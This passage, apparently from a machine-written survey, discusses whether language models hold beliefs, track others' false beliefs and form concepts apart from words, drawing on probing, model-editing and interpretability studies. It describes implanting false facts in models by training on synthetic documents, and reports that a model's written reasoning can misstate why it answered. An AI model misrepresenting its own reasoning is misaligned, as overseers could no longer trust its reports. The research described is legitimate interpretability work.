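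It is less obvious what training selects for. A model trained to predict text gets no direct reward for being right about the Eiffel Tower. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left descendants, and people still came to have many true beliefs.

Othello is a favourable case because the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein note that other researchers have suggested the model works out its moves from the board using thousands of separate rules of thumb. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) examined models trained on games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models could do well on the usual tests even when their internal representation of the problem was not fully coherent.

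### Four standards for a belief

Researchers have no board against which to check what a model has learned about cities or penguins, so they have looked for a general pattern of activity that distinguishes the sentences a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether such a pattern is belief-like, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The table applies these standards to a probe whose output suggests that a model believes 75 is larger than 50.

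| Standard | General requirement | Requirement for "75 is larger than 50" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on matters the model should know about. | The probe gives "true" for this sentence and the right answer for most other simple comparisons. |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording. | It also gives "true" for "50 is smaller than 75" and "false" for "75 is not larger than 50". |
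| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for every subject. | The probe works equally well on sentences about where cities are. |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces text. | Changing the pattern from "true" to "false" affects what the model writes about prices. |

For the last test, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and has found two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. The model recommends the $50 player because it is cheaper. If researchers alter the pattern and the model then recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", that is evidence that the model was using the pattern as a belief about the two numbers.

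Earlier work shows why no single standard is enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false, and the probes were highly accurate. But none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. It fell even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. So the probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

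Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had searched for a coherent pattern, which has the advantage that researchers don't need to know which statements are true. Their method also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded sentences using negation. Many patterns besides truth are coherent, so a model might instead be representing whether most people in the West believe a statement, or whether a statement is both true and easy to check online.

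Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) also included negated statements, and they identified directions in a model's activity that separate true statements from false ones. To test whether the model used these directions, they shifted its activity along them, which could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the model used them. However, the direction sometimes differed even between statements that a city is in a country and statements that it is not. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement.

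That would be a failure of uniformity, but it matters less than a failure of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because scattered beliefs would be hard for researchers to find. They accept that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Nobody requires a person's brain to mark every belief the same way. But if a model treated "75 is larger than 50" as true and "50 is smaller than 75" as false, it would be hard to say what it believed about the numbers.

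Belief also doesn't require a general mark of truth. The Othello model represents a black disc on a square without classifying any sentence as true. Malcolm's dog could believe that the cat is up the oak without judging any thought to be true, unless Davidson was right that every believer has the concept of belief. Models might therefore have beliefs about particular things even if researchers never find a reliable mark of truth.

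### Changing what a model believes

If a state works as a belief, changing it should change whatever depends on it. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the model GPT-J, which continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activity for the tower's name so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activity in one part of the network at a time. Restoring one middle layer did more to bring "Paris" back than restoring any other part, except the last steps before the output. They then adjusted that layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

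Other researchers soon found limits to this method. When they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", though someone who thought the tower was there might have. It also handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately, which suggests that such edits affect how a model responds to particular words more than what it takes to be true. But Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models that have learned that A is B often fail to answer that B is A. Some of their ordinary knowledge also works in only one direction, so the first failure may not come from the editing.

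In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically how deeply models hold implanted facts. They checked whether a model used the fact in questions several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether it kept to the fact when it had to examine its own answer or was challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact the same way as facts it had already learned. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the network directly had only shallow effects. Training the model on documents that another language model had written as if the fact were true often produced something that behaved much like genuine knowledge. This method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. The model gave these up more easily, and probes could distinguish them from what it had learned before.

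These results are better evidence of belief than any number of correct answers to direct questions, because they concern how one piece of information connects with others. They are also roughly what a holist would expect, since a claim that conflicts with much of what a model has learned has less to support it. A sceptic could say that the model has only learned how texts continue in a world where the claim is true. But if the model draws the right consequences in new cases and defends the claim under pressure, a dispositionalist, at least, would find it hard to say how that differs from believing the claim.

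### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants to go beyond finding single beliefs and explain what a system does in terms of its propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. He takes it from Davidson and from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out everything a man called Karl believes, desires and means from complete physical knowledge of him. Researchers have something close to such knowledge of a neural network, though nobody has it of a person.

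The goal would be a "thought logging" system, which uses the facts about a network's workings to produce a running list of its attitudes. In Chalmers's example, the log of a chess-playing system records the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time. In a neural network, he says, active judgements would be in the patterns of activity, while standing beliefs would be in the weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

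A list of active concepts would not be enough to tell what a system believes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it or has it as a goal, and a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that aims to start one.

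Current methods can't produce a log of this kind. Tracing a fact through a network, as Meng's team did, works for one fact at a time, and only for facts someone has thought to test. Most probes have the same limitation, and to train them researchers need to know which statements are true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress by training separate probes for names and for countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Researchers can combine the outputs into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works for many combinations of names and countries because the propositions are built from reusable parts, but the probes cover only the kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance.

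A sparse autoencoder does not require such a list. It is a second network that learns to redescribe a model's activity using a very large number of features, only a small fraction of which are active at once. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 100 were active at any time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. A log of such features could record unexpected concepts, but it mostly would not show how they combine. It might list "bridge" and "large" without showing whether the model judged the bridge to be large.

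Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which produces a log that seems to include their goals and probabilities. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this written reasoning can misstate why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out a great deal. The other methods have so far revealed little about goals. This also limits what they can show about belief, because on Stalnaker's account nobody can tell what a belief disposes a system to do without knowing what the system wants.

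To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows the log to contain "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. This is a reasonable way to start the research, but a successful log would not by itself settle whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people do. Chalmers treats that question as a separate project, and he thinks some of the remaining disagreement would be about how to use the word "belief".

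### Must a thinker be rational?

To think, a system must not only have thoughts but also move from one to another in the right way. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't do this. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it doesn't think.

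Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out Stoljar and Zhang's argument in detail before replying to it. Stoljar and Zhang call a system rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its starting beliefs entail or support the conclusion. On their view, a model would start from beliefs about which words tend to follow which. If it concluded from these that Paris is in France, it would be confusing facts about words with facts about cities. If it concluded only that the word "France" is likely to come next, its inference might be correct, but it would be thinking about nothing except words.

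Stoljar and Zhang defend the premise that thinkers are rational by imagining something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to deny that it thinks than to call it a thinker that is "in this egregious sense irrational". Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's proof doesn't conclude that the pupil wasn't reasoning. So an irrational system still thinks, because it makes inferences, even though they are incorrect.

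This reply doesn't refute the premise by itself. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that anything irrational would be a thinker but hold that nothing could be completely irrational. The pupil's mistake counts as reasoning partly because she gets so much else right. Davidson would agree, since he thought a creature can have beliefs only if they largely fit together. To answer this, Gottlieb and colleagues need an example of a mind that reasons, but always badly. They suggest that a mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as one that infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet". That is plausible for a mind that also has good rules, but much less so for one that has none.

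The claim that a model's evidence concerns only words is easier to question. The Othello model received only lists of moves, and it came to represent the board almost perfectly. If those representations count as beliefs, then the model responded correctly to its evidence and formed beliefs about the board, rather than about which symbols follow which. Similarly, a person who reads that Paris is in France receives only marks on a page, but she learns something about a city. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that she understands the marks and the model doesn't, but then their argument would depend on a separate argument about understanding.

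### Thinking by association only

Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if language models think at all, they probably do it only by association, as when the thought of salt brings pepper to mind. An association, unlike an inference, doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who got sick from eating poisoned fish may feel nauseated by the smell of fish for years, even though she knows the poison was to blame. Two things can weaken such an association: extinction, which is repeated experience of the first thing without the second, and counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite reward or punishment to the first thing.

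They then compare this with ways of changing a model. Suppose a model has learned from a tiny set of texts to follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on ordinary texts, in which "furiously" rarely comes next, gradually stops the model from doing so, which they class as extinction. If a model tells users that their questions are stupid, low ratings from human judges will stop it, which they class as counterconditioning. Making a model's choice of words more random doesn't target any particular connection, so it doesn't count for or against their view.

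Conversation is the hard case because people often give models reasons, and the models seem to respond to them. For example, a model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will match 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that a model can't acquire a belief from what a user tells it, because its beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. On their view, a thinker's reasons must be things the thinker believes, so new information from a user can't be the model's reason for its answer.

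This step is doubtful. They cite Chalmers for the claim that beliefs are in the weights, but he says this of standing beliefs. He places active judgements in the network's activity, which changes with every word. A person can reason from a judgement that she never stores. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument and correct themselves because of it, but minutes later they remember neither the argument nor the correction. If these people are responding to reasons, a model's unchanged weights don't show that it isn't responding to reasons.

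The results with implanted facts also fit poorly with the comparison to extinction. Weakening the link between "sleep" and "furiously" changes how a model continues "sleep", but training on documents can change a model's estimates about matters several steps away from anything in them. Gottlieb and colleagues could describe those steps as a chain of associations, and they may well be right when the chain is short. A model could name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by associating Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. Negation would be a better test, because "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" have the same associations but opposite consequences.

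Even if they are right, a model could still have propositional thoughts, because Gottlieb and colleagues allow that associations can connect whole propositions as well as single concepts. A mind that linked only single concepts would never think that anything was the case, since associating lawyers with dishonesty is not thinking that lawyers are dishonest. But a model that linked whole propositions could think that Paris is in France and then that France is in Europe, though it would not have reached the second thought by reasoning from the first.

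## Do language models track false beliefs?

A language model might have no beliefs of its own and still predict correctly what a mistaken person will do. Whether it can do this also matters for the debate about people. The research on deaf children and homesigners suggests that conversation helps people understand false beliefs, and is perhaps necessary. But it can't show that language is enough, because everyone who learns a language also has a body, lives among other people and may have some inborn understanding of minds. A text-only model has only language, so if it learns to reason about false beliefs, exposure to language can in principle produce that ability without those other things.

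Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* and tested it with GPT-3.

### Sean's book

The test passages were newly written, so they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back wanting to read, and the passage breaks off at "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". In a matching passage, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves. A reader who keeps track of what Sean knows will finish the first passage with "box" and the second with "basket".

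Each passage mentions both places twice, and the versions vary in which place comes first and which comes last, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the place mentioned most often or most recently. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages.

GPT-3 gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5% of the passages, where guessing would give 50%. People who read one passage each and typed the missing word were right 82.7% of the time. Whether Sean had watched Anna still helped to predict people's answers after Trott and colleagues allowed for GPT-3's probabilities, so people were responding to something about Sean's knowledge that GPT-3's probabilities didn't capture.

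The size of the gap depends on which participants are counted. The researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for giving a wrong answer when asked where the object was at the beginning and at the end. With everyone included, people scored only 55.8%, far below GPT-3. The exclusion was reasonable because the researchers had planned it in advance and three quarters of the wrong answers named neither place, which suggests that these people weren't reading. But GPT-3 answered both questions correctly for only 86% of the passages, so some of its mistakes about Sean's belief may come from getting the book's location wrong.

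GPT-3 had also learned from more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, so even a perfect score would not have shown that children could learn to track false beliefs from language alone. Children may learn more from each word, though, because the people speaking to them react to them and talk about what is in front of them.

### Higher scores and new failures

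Michal Kosinski reported better results using forty false-belief tasks written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Kosinski argued that this ability had emerged from learning to predict text.

Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that a small change could undo this kind of success. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person would believe the label. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a much broader set of tests, and Winnie Street and colleagues reported that models had reached adult level on tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks.

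Much of this work used a few commercial models whose training data are secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues therefore tested 41 text-only models that anyone can download, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on the passages about Sean and others (*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, 2026). Only 14 clearly distinguished the passages in which the character saw the object move from those in which he didn't. The average score was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, while people scored 82.7%. Larger models generally did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but a version of Llama 3 five times as large as the best models scored only 73.4%.

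The passages had been public for years by then, so newer models might have been trained on them. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can check whether it includes the passages.

One result bears on de Villiers's idea that children learn about false beliefs from complement clauses. Both people and models were more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". "Thinks" is apparently a cue that John is wrong. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model, so a learner could pick up this cue from text alone. But people were more sensitive than any of the models when working out what John thinks from what he has seen.

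These scores may understate what models can do, because the models had to answer with the next word and could not reason in writing first. The study also left out the leading commercial models. Trott and colleagues think it plausible that these would do better, but a good score would not show what language alone can teach, because the companies disclose too little about how they trained the models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines a more demanding test, whether a model can plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. This may be harder for models, since Yuling Gu and colleagues reported in 2024 a gap between inferring what someone knows and applying it.

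### Beer, coffee and who saw what

A test score can't show how a model gets its answers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model with 80 layers, as it answered questions about very simple stories. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

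As the model reads, a process called attention lets its list of numbers for one word take in information from an earlier word's. When the model reaches "coffee", it can't yet know what the question will be. According to Prakash and colleagues, it attaches labels that will let it find the information later:

1. It marks the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
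2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own mark. This binds the character, the container and the drink together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt, where the answer will come.
4. From there, attention looks back for a drink with matching marks, finds "coffee", and brings forward the mark "second drink" but not yet the word.
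5. Attention looks back again, this time for the second drink, and brings forward the word "coffee".

In this kind of retrieval, called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. It puts one with the information and the other where the information will be needed, then matches the two copies to find the information.

To test this account, they ran the model on two stories and copied its activity at a particular word and layer from the second run into the first. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activity at the end of the prompt from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected, since the model has already retrieved the word by then. But when they copied it from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the answer became "beer", which is the wrong answer to the first story and doesn't appear in the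 second. This makes sense if they copied the mark "first drink", which refers to tea in the second story and beer in the first.

The table lists this test and others. The first three rows are about what Carla believes is in her cup, and the last two are about what Bob believes is in it.

| Where they replaced the activity | Source of the new activity | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
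| End of the prompt | Carla comes first, and the drinks are new | After 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |
| End of the prompt | The same story | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| The words "beer" and "coffee" | The original story with its two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| The sentence about what Bob can see | Bob can see what Carla does | 10–23 | "unknown" to "coffee" |
| The question and the words after it | The same story | After 31 | "unknown" to "coffee" |

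In the third test, only the order of the words in the story differed. The model's answer still changed, so by those layers it was relying on the marks attached to "beer" and "coffee".

The last two tests are about visibility. If the story adds that Bob cannot observe Carla's actions, the model should say that his belief about the cup is "unknown", since nothing in the story links Bob to the cup. If Bob can observe her, it should say "coffee". The model seems to handle this with another lookback, in which it gives the sentence about what Bob can see a separate mark. When it processes the words of the question, it uses that mark to look back to the sentence and retrieve information about Carla, probably her order mark, so that what she did with the cup can affect the belief it attributes to Bob.

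Part of the evidence for this step is that, between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activity at both the sentence and the question had the expected effect, but replacing it at only one of them didn't. If retrieval requires the activity at the two places to match, changing only one would prevent it.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and a smaller one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, work in much the same way. But Prakash and colleagues chose all three models because they did well on these stories, and analysed only cases that the models got right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is smaller still, answered correctly for 35% of the stories without a sentence about visibility and 9% of those with one.

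The instructions also helped the model by telling it that a character forms a belief only by doing something or seeing it happen, and that it should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief. If Bob can't see Carla, he has no belief about what is in the cup, unlike Sean, whose belief has become false. The evidence on false beliefs is only preliminary and comes from another set of stories called BigToM. In those stories, replacing the model's activity for a character who saw a change with its activity for one who didn't, or the reverse, switched its answer between the true and the false belief. The steps looked similar to those in the first set, but the model encoded the marks in a different part of its activity. So it seems to have a procedure that it can apply in both settings, rather than a single store of everybody's beliefs.

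Much of this procedure isn't specific to belief, since the model could use the same marks to answer what Carla put in the cup. A newer paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), also locates the difference between belief and reality in how a model routes information, and reports that beliefs about beliefs reuse the same slot. A model might therefore answer questions about beliefs mostly by using a general system for tracking things in a story, with an extra step that depends on who could see what.

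### When the mistaken person is the user

In all these stories the mistaken person is a character. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested models when the mistaken person is the user. Suppose a user writes that she believes penguins can fly, then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even though penguins can't fly. The 15 models tested were right about the user's false beliefs only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief was someone else's.

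The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. But Diario de León's *Las dudas de ChatGPT* reports that when the false belief belonged to a third person, the newer models were right 95% of the time and the older ones 79%.

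That contrast suggests that the newer models can represent a false belief, and that they fail for some other reason when the belief is the user's. "I believe that" is often a cautious way of making a claim, and developers want chatbots to correct false claims. A model might therefore answer whether penguins can fly instead of whether the user believes they can. If so, the mistake resembles that of a child who understands the story about Sally but can't help saying where the marble really is.

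This is still a serious failure, particularly on Davidson's view, because an interpreter has to keep what a speaker believes separate from what is true. A model fails to do this when it tells a user she doesn't believe something she has just said she believes, even if it does well with stories about Sean. Nobody seems to have published results on this test for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest ones still make the mistake.

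### Do the tests measure the same thing in models and people?

Trott and colleagues describe several ways to interpret a model's success. The most generous is to judge models by the same standard as infants and apes. If an ape's glance at the right haystack is evidence that it tracks what the man believes, then GPT-3's preference for "box" is evidence too, perhaps of a weaker form of the human ability. Others deny from the start that a system without a body or a social life could attribute beliefs. They must conclude that the false-belief task is a poor test, since a system can pass it without that ability. No behaviour could change their minds about models, so the tests can't settle this dispute.

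Ullman holds that the task can be valid for people but not for models, because we judge whether someone understands minds partly by how they reach their answers. An advantage of this view is that researchers can investigate it by looking inside a model. His transparent-bag test suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned how stories about misleading labels usually go. The experiments with Bob and Carla are evidence that some other models do more than that, because a model that had only learned how such stories end would not be expected to answer "beer" when its order marks changed.

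But the procedure in those experiments may be fairly simple. It links a character, a container and its contents, which resembles the "registering" that Apperly and Butterfill attribute to infants. A system like that could say where Sean will look for his book, but it might not work out that someone who mistakes a pen for a flower will try to smell it. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of tests for models, includes mistakes about where things are, what containers hold, what other people believe and what something is. Success with the last kind would be better evidence that a model represents how someone else sees things. People may also rely on simple processes more often than we suppose. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses "submentalizing" for general processes that can produce the same behaviour as reasoning about minds.

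The philosopher Marta Halina has proposed testing animals in many situations that look different but all prevent somebody from seeing, such as closed eyes, a barrier or a turned head. Trott and colleagues recommend the same approach for models. A subject that treats all these situations alike is more likely to be responding to what the other knows than to any one cue. By that standard, some text-only models do poorly. The instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters was among the best on the passages about Sean, but on the stories about Bob and Carla it scored 52% without a sentence about visibility and 36% with one. The two tests differ in format as well as content, so the comparison is rough, but a general ability to track beliefs ought to carry over better than this. The same objection could apply to people, whose scores on different tests of theory of mind often correlate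 poorly.

There is good evidence that text-only models have some ability to follow what a character knows, but little evidence that this ability is general. Nobody knows whether the remaining gap between these models and people comes from the models' lack of perception or social life, something inborn in people, or just the models' size and training. One way to find out would be to train models on about as much language as a child hears and test them. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) takes a step towards this by tracking models' performance on the passages about Sean during training. If a model could match people after reading only as much language as a ten-year-old has heard, it would be much harder to argue that children need anything more than language and a general ability to learn from it.

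## Do language models form concepts separate from their words?

On the communicative view, a text-only model needs both language and a conceptual faculty to think. It might lack that faculty and only write as if it had one. It might have formed one in training. Or it might reason with the same machinery it uses to build sentences, in which case a machine could think without a separate conceptual faculty even if people can't.

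A language model's concepts could be separate from its words in several senses. Its concept of a book is independent of any one language if the same internal representation serves for "book" and the French "livre". The concept is independent of the model's output if it affects the model's reasoning even when the model isn't about to write a word for it. A stricter requirement is that researchers can damage the model's grammar without impairing its reasoning, and vice versa, as brain injuries sometimes do in people. A representation shared by English and French wouldn't necessarily meet this requirement. It could still belong to a system for processing language, since the human language network also responds in much the same way to different languages.

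### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, introduced the distinction that most of this research uses, between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to produce and understand well-formed language. It includes knowing that the verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" agrees with "dogs", even though "bedroom" is closer, and that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, a grasp of the situation and an understanding of other people. For example, to tell a boy that he can't go to a bar because he is 15, a speaker needs to know about age limits as well as grammar.

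Mahowald's team, which included Fedorenko, based this distinction on the evidence from brain scans and aphasia. They wanted to correct two common mistakes. People tend to assume that a system that writes fluently must also think well, and critics tend to assume that one that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. GPT-2 is a counterexample to both. Its continuation of "The meaning of life is" included the claim that "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

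Mahowald and colleagues argued that learning to predict the next word is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence, which might also require further training or a connection to other systems, such as a calculator. They suggested that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the two, which could be built in by designers or emerge in training. They also accepted that a model can learn many non-linguistic abilities from text, because people put so much of their knowledge into words.

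When they wrote, models' functional competence was patchy, but the gap has since narrowed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models, which were right 85% of the time on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, their weakest area. These figures overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers needed tasks that the models could do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) attributes the recent gains in reasoning to intensive training after the word-prediction stage. If that is right, the gains fit the prediction that functional competence needs more than word prediction. Finding out whether the two competences use separate mechanisms requires looking inside the models.

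### One concept in several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied how Llama 2, a text-only model, translates single words. They prompted it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese in one run, and "book" from German into Italian in another. They then copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first run, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". When they copied a layer between about the 12th and the 16th, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". When they copied a later layer, it gave "libro", Italian for "book". So the model apparently determines the output language before the concept to express.

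This result fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept and the language independently, or it might have separate German and French concepts of a book and a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and replaced the activity for the French word for "lemon" with that average. If every language had its own concept, the average should not have represented any of them clearly. But the model gave the Chinese word for "book", and with a higher probability than when the activity came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this increase.

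The model could also define a word from the averaged activity, at least as well as when it was given the word. Several other models translated better from an average too. This is strong evidence that the models use representations that don't belong to any one language. But it covers only very simple concepts, and none specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A representation of a book also isn't yet a thought, because it can't be true or false.

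In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a whole prompt to an answer. They broke down the model's activity into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features influenced which others. According to Willison's (2025) summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The similarity therefore extended beyond single words to the steps between prompt and answer. But each tracing covers only one prompt, and a researcher has to interpret every feature, so a few tracings can't show how general the sharing is.

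A model trained mostly on English may have shared representations that lie closer to English words than to any others without being English. Chris Wendler and others found in 2024 that when researchers translate a model's middle layers directly into words, English words appear before words of the language the model is about to write. This could mean that the model thinks in English and then translates, in which case its medium of thought would be a natural language. However, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that languages converge in the middle layers whether or not English dominates the training texts.

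### Words the model doesn't write

Anthropic's researchers returned to the question in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They wanted to identify the words a Claude model is ready to produce at each point, even if it never produces them. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how much a small change in a layer's activity would raise the chance of that word appearing, then or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each word. They could then list the words whose directions were most active, or swap one word's direction for another's.

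When the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" became active in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated step, and the answer changed as expected for 70% of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps also worked between languages. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were active before it answered in Chinese. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model wrote the Chinese word for "long".

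Another experiment separates writing a language from thinking about it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the model's ability to write Spanish doesn't depend on the representation it uses to answer questions about Spanish.

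Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each point, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify reviews as positive or negative, and answer multiple-choice questions. It could answer almost no questions that required an unstated step, and it got much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. The damage doesn't match the distinction between language and thought, since the model could still recall facts but wrote much worse sonnets. The researchers describe the lost abilities as flexible reasoning and the remaining ones as automatic processing.

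These representations are plainly independent of the model's immediate output, but less independent of words. The researchers found them by looking for dispositions to say particular words, and those dispositions had most of the effect on the model's answers. In one test, they split the model's representation of an unstated step into a part explained by word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-related part changed the answers to 61% of 90 questions, although that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variation. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of the answers, and only 6% when the researchers held the word-related part fixed.

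The active words form a list rather than a sentence, so the model must keep track of how the concepts combine in some other way. This limits the support that the result might give to the view that people think in inner speech. The method can also detect only concepts that have a single word, or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, shows up as two separate words. These Claude models can take images as well as text, so the results don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

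### Damaging language and reasoning separately

To test for separate components, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They used it to pick out units of a language model, and switching those units off made the model significantly worse at linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Han and colleagues report mixed results from using the same approach to look for units that support reasoning.

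Hanna and colleagues started from tasks instead, choosing five that test formal competence and five that test functional competence. They looked for each task's circuit in five models. A circuit is a small part of the network, usually no more than 5% of it, that can do the task even when the researchers disrupt everything else. The circuits for formal tasks had little in common with the circuits for functional ones. But the formal circuits also had little in common with one another, whereas the human language network handles grammar and word meaning together. There was more sign of a division when the researchers tested circuits on tasks other than their own. Circuits did better on other tasks that test the same kind of competence than on tasks that test the other kind.

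The study by Han and colleagues, which also comes from Fedorenko's group, is much larger. It covers 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and include text-only models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then gave every neuron, one of the network's simple units, a score for its importance to the task:

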